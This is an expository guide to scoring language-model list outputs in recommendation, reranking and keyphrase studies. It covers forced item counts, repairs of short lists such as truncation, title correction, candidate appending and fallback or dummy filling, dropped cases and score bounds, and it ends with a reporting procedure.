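Forcing a model to return k items is safe only if at least k correct items exist and the model can find them. Reordering meets both conditions because the prompt contains every passage. If the model repeats a passage number to reach k, code can detect the repeat. Choosing from a supplied catalogue is also fairly safe if enough products fit the request, but the Qwen 2.5 results are a reason to check precision. Asking for ten animals is probably low-risk, although none of these studies tested open-ended suggestions.

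The side-effects study shows that a large n isn't enough for factual questions. The evaluator also needs evidence that the model knows the answers, such as good precision on longer lists from the same topic. Extraction is the riskiest case because n varies between documents and whoever writes the schema usually doesn't know it. Setting a maximum avoids most of the padding but can make the model miss items, so it is often safest to set no number and ask for everything in the document.

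When these conditions don't hold, forcing replaces a visible shortfall with a hidden error. If a model asked for ten items returns only six, all correct, the shortfall is obvious. If the software forces four more, the list looks complete, and only a check against the correct answers reveals the false ones. A fixed divisor also favours filling every slot, because false items don't lower the score.

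An evaluator can measure the effect of an enforced minimum by running each model with and without it on a sample of questions with known answers. If most of the added items are correct, the model had been stopping too soon and the minimum helps. If most are wrong, the shorter list was more accurate.

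## Repairing lists and reporting the comparison

Evaluators who accept a short list still have to score it alongside full ones, and many repair it first. Repair means any change that code makes to a list after the model finishes writing and before scoring. It takes little compute and, unlike an automatic retry, doesn't give the model another chance to pad the list. But a repaired list partly reflects the code, so its score may not support a claim about the model alone.

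### Removing and correcting items

If a model returns 12 items when the prompt asks for ten, the evaluator usually keeps the first ten, so that no system gets extra attempts. This works for ranked lists, but if the prompt didn't ask for the best items first, the cut may remove good ones and penalise the model for their position. The exact-count rate should be calculated from the uncut lists, because a list cut from 12 items to ten would be wrongly counted as exact.

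Removing a repeated item moves every later item up one rank. A correct item that moves from rank 5 to rank 4 scores 0.43 in nDCG instead of 0.39.

The order of these two repairs also matters. Suppose two of the 12 items are repeats, both in the first ten places. Removing the repeats first leaves ten items, but cutting to ten first leaves eight. Removing repeats first lets extra items replace them, an advantage that a model returning exactly ten items doesn't have. Cutting first is therefore fairer for comparing models, although a shop that cares only about what customers see may prefer the other order.

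Code can also correct an item instead of removing it. In *Beyond Utility*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked seven language models to recommend films from a list of 20, one of which was correct. Some models wrote titles that didn't exist. The researchers tried four ways of replacing each invented title with a similar real one, three of which compare embeddings (numerical representations of text). The table gives the share of 1,000 users whose correct film was in the first five places.

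| Model | No correction | Text-Embedding-3-Small | BERT embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.327 | 0.401 | 0.345 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.620 | 0.677 | 0.623 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.663 | 0.665 | 0.663 |
| GPT-4o | 0.734 | 0.735 | 0.734 |

Claude 3 Haiku overtakes GPT-3.5 with one method but stays behind it with the other. Its lead of 12 users in 1,000 could be chance, but the correction alone explains its gain of 57 users, because the outputs are the same. GPT-4o's result barely changes because only 0.4% of its titles were invented, compared with 6.6% for Claude 3 Haiku.

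Whether such a correction is fair depends on the error. If a model gets one detail of a title wrong, replacing the title is little more than careful parsing. But Jiang and colleagues report that models also left out parts of titles or combined several, and that these errors are hard to trace to one real item. In those cases the code, rather than the model, may be choosing which item to recommend.

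### Appending the missing candidates

In reranking, the code knows which passages the model left out and can put them back. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues describe how RankLLM does this. Suppose a prompt contains 20 passages, numbered in the order in which a first-stage search engine ranked them, and the model returns 14 numbers with a sentence of explanation:

4, 9, 1, 12, 7, 2, 15, 9, 3, 18, 6, 11, 5, 14

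1. The code removes the explanation and keeps the 14 numbers.
2. It removes the second 9, which leaves 13 different passages.
3. It appends the seven missing passages in their original order: 8, 10, 13, 16, 17, 19, 20.

The repaired list has all 20 passages. The model ordered the first 13, and the search engine ordered the last seven, or 35% of the list. The score depends partly on the search engine's first-stage ranking, so it measures the combined system.

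The effect on the score depends on how many places the evaluator counts. RankLLM's default score is nDCG over the first ten places, and in this example the model filled all ten. If the model had returned only four passages, the search engine would have filled the other six.

If a model returns nothing, the repaired list is just the search engine's ranking. In the RankLLM experiments, that ranking came from BM25, a standard keyword-matching method. BM25 alone scored 0.506 on the 2019 TREC queries, and GPT-4o-mini with the RankGPT prompt scored 0.734. A model that returned nothing for every query would therefore still get 69% of GPT-4o-mini's score.

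The repair also treats every omission as a low ranking, which is reasonable if the model listed the best passages and then stopped, but not if it skipped some by accident. With 100 candidates, only the top ten of each group of 20 go on to the next group, so a passage the code appends in place 14 can't reach the final top ten, even if it is the most relevant of the hundred.

GPT-4o-mini left out passages far more often with the APEER prompt than with the RankGPT prompt, yet the two scored almost the same on the 2019 queries, at 0.7335 and 0.7338. APEER was 1.3 points ahead on the 2020 queries and 1 to 2 points behind in each of the next three years. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues credit the repair for keeping the scores competitive. The model may also have omitted mainly passages that belonged near the bottom, which would barely lower the score even if they weren't restored in BM25's order.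 An evaluator could separate these explanations by appending the missing passages in random order and scoring again. If the score falls, BM25's order was contributing to it.

### Filling from another recommender

When the prompt doesn't contain the candidates, a second, simpler system called a fallback recommender can supply the missing items. Bellogín and Said (2021), in *Improving Accountability in Recommender Systems Research Through Reproducibility*, warn that fallbacks change the accuracy scores and give every system full coverage, so each appears able to recommend something to everyone.

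They illustrate this with predictions of four film ratings. One system predicts all four, with an average error of 0.75 stars. Another predicts only two, with an average error of 0.50. If the two missing predictions count as zero stars, the second system's error rises to 1.75. If a default of three stars replaces the missing predictions, half of its predictions are the same fixed number, but its error falls to 0.25, a third of the first system's, because both of those films happened to be rated three.

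Short lists are often filled out with popular items, which can be hard to beat. *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems* (2026) tested recommendations for users with little history, in three runs of 500 users each. It reports a hit rate over ten places of 0.268 for a plain list of popular items and 0.008 for a language-model reranker. Much of the gap arose because the earlier search seldom gave the reranker the right items. If the popular list's hits were spread evenly over its ten places, adding three popular items to a seven-item list would raise its hit rate by about 0.08, ten times the reranker's own score.

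Conventional recommenders seldom need their lists filled. *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024) compared a language model with nearest-neighbour methods, a popularity list and random choice. These baselines choose only from valid titles, so filling would raise only the language model's score. However, Bellogín and Said found that some recommender libraries apply a fallback by default, so repair can also favour a conventional baseline without the evaluator having chosen it.

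Aouali, Vasile and colleagues (2026) are more open about filling short lists in *RecoAtlas*. Their benchmark gives a shopping request, such as "I want to become a guitarist", to an agent, which is a language model that can use search tools. The agent has to return between three and seven products, with the exact number depending on a hidden set of products that a real customer bought or rated highly. If it returns too few, the software can add other products that the agent's searches found, in their stored order, and it marks each one as an addition. The software similarly repairs the list from the baseline, which uses no language model, by restoring products in their original order if removing near-duplicates leaves the list short.

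The researchers accurately describe the additions as part of the agent under test. The agent's searches found the added products, but the agent didn't choose them.

### The case for and against dummy filling

Dummy filling adds only wrong items, so a list gains no correct answers from outside the model. *ERU-KG* (2025), a keyphrase study, gives the main argument for this method, that scoring should not favour models that produce fewer phrases. Dummies remove that advantage and, unlike real filler, don't make the score depend on the quality of a search engine or a popularity list.

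Boudin and Aizawa object that filling short lists with dummies lowers the scores of the models that produced them and undermines comparison with earlier work, much of which used unfilled scores under the same name. More basically, dummies penalise a complete list when fewer than k correct items exist. They also remove the penalty for padding, since a wrong guess replaces a dummy that already counted as wrong.

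The argument for filling short lists with dummies is therefore strong when every request has at least k correct answers and the user needs k items, but weak for keyphrases, since many documents have fewer than five correct ones. Even where filling is appropriate, using k as the denominator of precision gives the same precision and F1 without adding false entries to the saved lists. Anyone who uses dummies should also report an unfilled score, as Mohan and colleagues do by giving F1@M alongside their filled F1 at 5.

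### Cutting every list to the shortest

An evaluator can also equalise length by cutting every system's list to the length of the shortest one for the same request. If system A returns ten items and system B returns four, the evaluator compares the first four from each.

Cutting A's list to the length of B's helps show whether B's early choices are better, but it no longer tests which model can supply ten good items. In the earlier example, all four of B's items and five of A's ten were correct. If A's correct items are at ranks 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, A's precision after the cut is 0.50 and B's is 1.00. The cut removes three of A's correct items, while B receives no penalty for the six items it didn't supply.

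The result can also depend on which other systems are included. If every list is cut to the length of the shortest and a third system returns a single item, the evaluator has to compare A and B on one item each. If the third system returns an empty list, nothing is left to compare. It is safer to cut the lists separately for each pair of systems and to treat the result as a supplement to the main score.

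### Dropping short cases

Some evaluators exclude failed outputs from the average. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Domain Recommendation Ability of Large Language Models*, had a language model rank products in one category, such as films, using purchases in another, such as music. They skipped refusals, which they describe only as occasional. In around 3% of cases, the model named products that weren't among the candidates or left some out. They filtered out these mismatches, but their wording doesn't make clear whether they removed the wrong items or the whole case.

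Losing 3% of cases has a limited effect on a score between 0 and 1. If two systems each lose 3% of their cases, a lead of more than about 3.1 points on the remaining cases would hold whatever the lost cases would have scored, but a smaller lead might not. The 3% is an overall figure, so a single model could have a much higher rate.

Larger losses can reverse a result. Suppose two systems answer 100 queries, 70 easy and 30 hard, and are asked for ten items each time. System A always returns ten items, with a precision of 0.80 on easy queries and 0.40 on hard ones. System B returns ten items for every easy query, with a precision of 0.75, and for five hard queries, with a precision of 0.40. For the other 25 hard queries, it returns short lists with two correct items each.

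| Treatment of short lists | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them and divide by k | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Drop each system's own short lists | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Drop those 25 queries for both systems | 0.77 | 0.73 |

System A is better than system B on easy queries and no worse on hard ones, but B scores higher if the evaluator drops only B's failures, because B's average then comes almost entirely from easy queries. Dropping the same queries for both systems puts A ahead again, although the comparison then ignores most of the hard queries.

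Statisticians distinguish several patterns of missing data, and *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples for language models. Rate limits and slow connections can remove answers at random, which makes a score less precise but doesn't favour any model. In other cases, the chance of a missing answer depends on the question or on whether the answer would have been wrong, and dropping wrong answers raises the score.

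Failures are often uneven across prompts and models. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59% of prompts containing a biography, even after reruns. Most of the other answers discussed the issue without giving a rating, and such answers were more common for conservative personas than for liberal ones. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked the work of others, and about 18,000 of 193,000 outputs were left without a label, with failure rates that varied between models. These studies asked for single answers instead of lists, but dropping cases has the same effect on both.

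*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also excludes invalid outputs, 1.51% of the total, but publishes the share of valid outputs for each model, task and prompt type, so readers can see whether one model lost more outputs than the others. Aouali and colleagues instead count invalid reports as zero. In a test on musical instruments, one of their trained models recovered 7.33% of the hidden products, with 92.65% of its reports valid. Dropping the invalid reports would have raised its score to 7.91% and widened its lead over a model with no invalid reports from 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points.

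Excluding cases because of the question is safer than excluding them because of the output. *An Empirical Study on Neural Keyphrase Generation* kept documents that had no correct phrases of the type under test. Every model scores zero on these documents, and the researchers warn that their average scores may be lower than those in earlier studies that removed them. Removing such documents affects every model equally, so it is fair as long as the evaluator separately checks whether models can return an empty list.

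### When a repair is acceptable

A repair must not use the reference answers, but it can do so by accident. For example, if a data file stores each user's one correct film followed by 19 wrong ones, and the code appends missing candidates in file order, a model that returns nothing gets a perfect score. Shuffling the candidates beforehand, as Liu and colleagues do, prevents this error.

The evaluator should also choose the rule before seeing the scores. In the film test, two of the four ways of correcting titles put Claude 3 Haiku ahead of GPT-3.5 and two put it behind, so an evaluator who chose the rule afterwards could pick the winner. Sometimes the evaluator finds a fault in the rule and has to change it late. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, studied whether a model's earlier yes-or-no verdicts influence its next one, and found that the study's first parser recognised "no" more readily than "yes".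 Correcting the parser changed the main effect, a standardised difference, from −0.14 to −0.17 on the same responses. Temkit published both figures, so readers can judge how much the change mattered.

The same repair code should run on every system's lists, including the baselines'. Otherwise the evaluator is comparing one system with another system plus its repairs. Even with the same code, a system with more gaps gets more filler. And if one reranker starts from BM25 and another from a stronger search engine, the same rule gives the second better filler.

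The evaluator should therefore report what share of the items the repair supplied, calculated over the places that count towards the score. In the RankLLM example, the repair supplied 35% of the whole list but none of the first ten places. The share of correct items that came from the repair is even more informative, because two systems can each have 10% filler while the filler supplies none of the correct items in one and half of them in the other.

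A repair that meets all these conditions is honest, but the repaired score still doesn't measure the model alone. Filling a list with popular items, for example, can make a weak model look good. The repaired score is the right one for choosing a finished product, because customers will see the repaired list, but models should be compared on their scores before repair.

### Bounds for empty places

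When a list is too short, an evaluator can calculate the lowest and highest scores it could have received instead of guessing the missing items. If a model returns m items when asked for k, and c of the returned items are correct, the lowest possible precision is c/k, which counts every missing item as wrong. The highest is (c + k − m)/k, which counts every missing item as correct. If only n correct items exist, that numerator can't exceed n.

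System B returned four items, all correct, when k was 10. The six missing items could have been correct or incorrect, so its precision at 10 is between 0.4 and 1.0. With 12 correct items available, its recall is between 4/12 and 10/12. If only six correct items existed, its precision could be at most 0.6.

System A had a full list with five correct items, so its precision is exactly 0.5. That lies inside B's range, so the comparison doesn't settle which system would do better with ten items each. B would win if at least two of its six missing items were correct. Reporting this threshold lets readers judge whether a model with four correct answers out of four would get two of the next six right. Models tend to give their surest answers first, so the later items would probably be less accurate.

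If the user needed ten items, the lower bound of 0.4 is also B's actual precision. The upper bound is only the precision a longer list might have had.

Temkit applied the same idea to unreadable answers, which made up 7.09% of the responses and came mostly from two models. Setting every unreadable answer to the value that most weakened the effect changed it from −0.17 to −0.03, and setting them all to the value that most strengthened it changed it to −0.32. The effect stayed negative, but its size could vary tenfold. For reranking, the evaluator can put the missing passages in the best and then the worst possible order. Both orders use the reference answers, which is acceptable here because they produce limits and not a score for the system.

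### A reporting procedure

1. Save the raw outputs and separate any requests that have fewer than k correct answers, since a short list may be right for those.
2. For each system, report the exact-count rate and the mean returned count before any filling.
3. Report the main score with both the fixed and the returned divisor.
4. If there is a repair, report the score before and after it, the share of places it filled and the score of the filler alone.
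5. Report the bounds for the empty places.

The table gives an example, and **all its figures are invented**. Two models answer 200 requests for ten items, every request has at least ten correct answers, and popular items fill the empty places. For simplicity, the scores pool all 200 lists instead of averaging a separate score for each list.

| Invented results | Model A | Model B | Popular items only |
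|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-count rate | 96% | 60% | 100% |
| Mean returned count | 9.9 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Precision, returned divisor | 0.505 | 0.550 | 0.200 |
| Precision, fixed divisor (before repair) | 0.500 | 0.440 | 0.200 |
| Bounds for empty places | 0.500–0.510 | 0.440–0.640 | 0.200 |
| Precision after repair | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.200 |
| Share of places filled by repair | 1% | 20% | 0% |
| Share of correct items from repair | 0.4% | 8.3% | – |

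A larger share of model B's items are correct, but model A returns more correct items in total. The repair closes nearly two thirds of the gap under the fixed divisor, but it does so with items that B didn't return. B would catch up with A if it filled about 30% of its 400 empty places with correct items. This is plausible, since 55% of the items it returned were correct, and the evaluator could test it by giving both models a prompt that produces fuller lists. Reporting only one of the precision rows would show a clear winner and hide the question of whether B could catch up.

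Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) already publish part of such a table in *Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, reporting repeats and items outside the catalogue alongside accuracy. When they asked GPT-4o for ten toys, 89.6% of its items weren't in the catalogue, leaving about one usable item per list. Its hit rate of 0.3% is therefore a poor measure of how well it predicts a customer's taste.

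In a separate test, they counted how often a reply marked exactly ten items. Llama 3 8B, with constrained decoding for the titles but no training on the task, did so for 71.7% of requests for games, 70.3% for films and 39.6% for toys. Its hit rate was 2.6% for games, 3.0% for films and 4.0% for toys, so readers could not have told from hit rates alone that the toy lists had the wrong length most often.

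### Checking a published comparison

A reader can first look for the number of items each system returned. If the paper gives only k, the lists may have been full, short or repaired. The text on parsing, often in an appendix, may mention filtering, skipped outputs or a fallback. If the evaluators dropped cases, the reader should check whether they dropped the same ones for every system.

A paper's precision formula isn't enough to show how it treats short lists, because code may have changed the lists before scoring. Martínez-Cruz and colleagues divide by the number of phrases returned or by k, whichever is smaller, which looks like the returned divisor. But if an evaluator first pads short lists with dummy phrases to reach k entries, the same formula divides by k. The scoring code, if the researchers have released it, shows whether the lists were padded.

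If the evaluators filled the gaps with real items, the baseline is the score that the method supplying those items gets on its own. For example, a reranker that scores 0.52 after its lists are filled in from BM25 has added little if BM25 alone scores 0.51.

The last check compares the leading system's margin with the share of places the other system left empty. With the fixed divisor, filling those places can raise the other system's precision by no more than that share. Short lists therefore can't explain all of a ten-point lead if the other system left 4% of its places empty, but they could explain all of a two-point lead if it left 15% empty.
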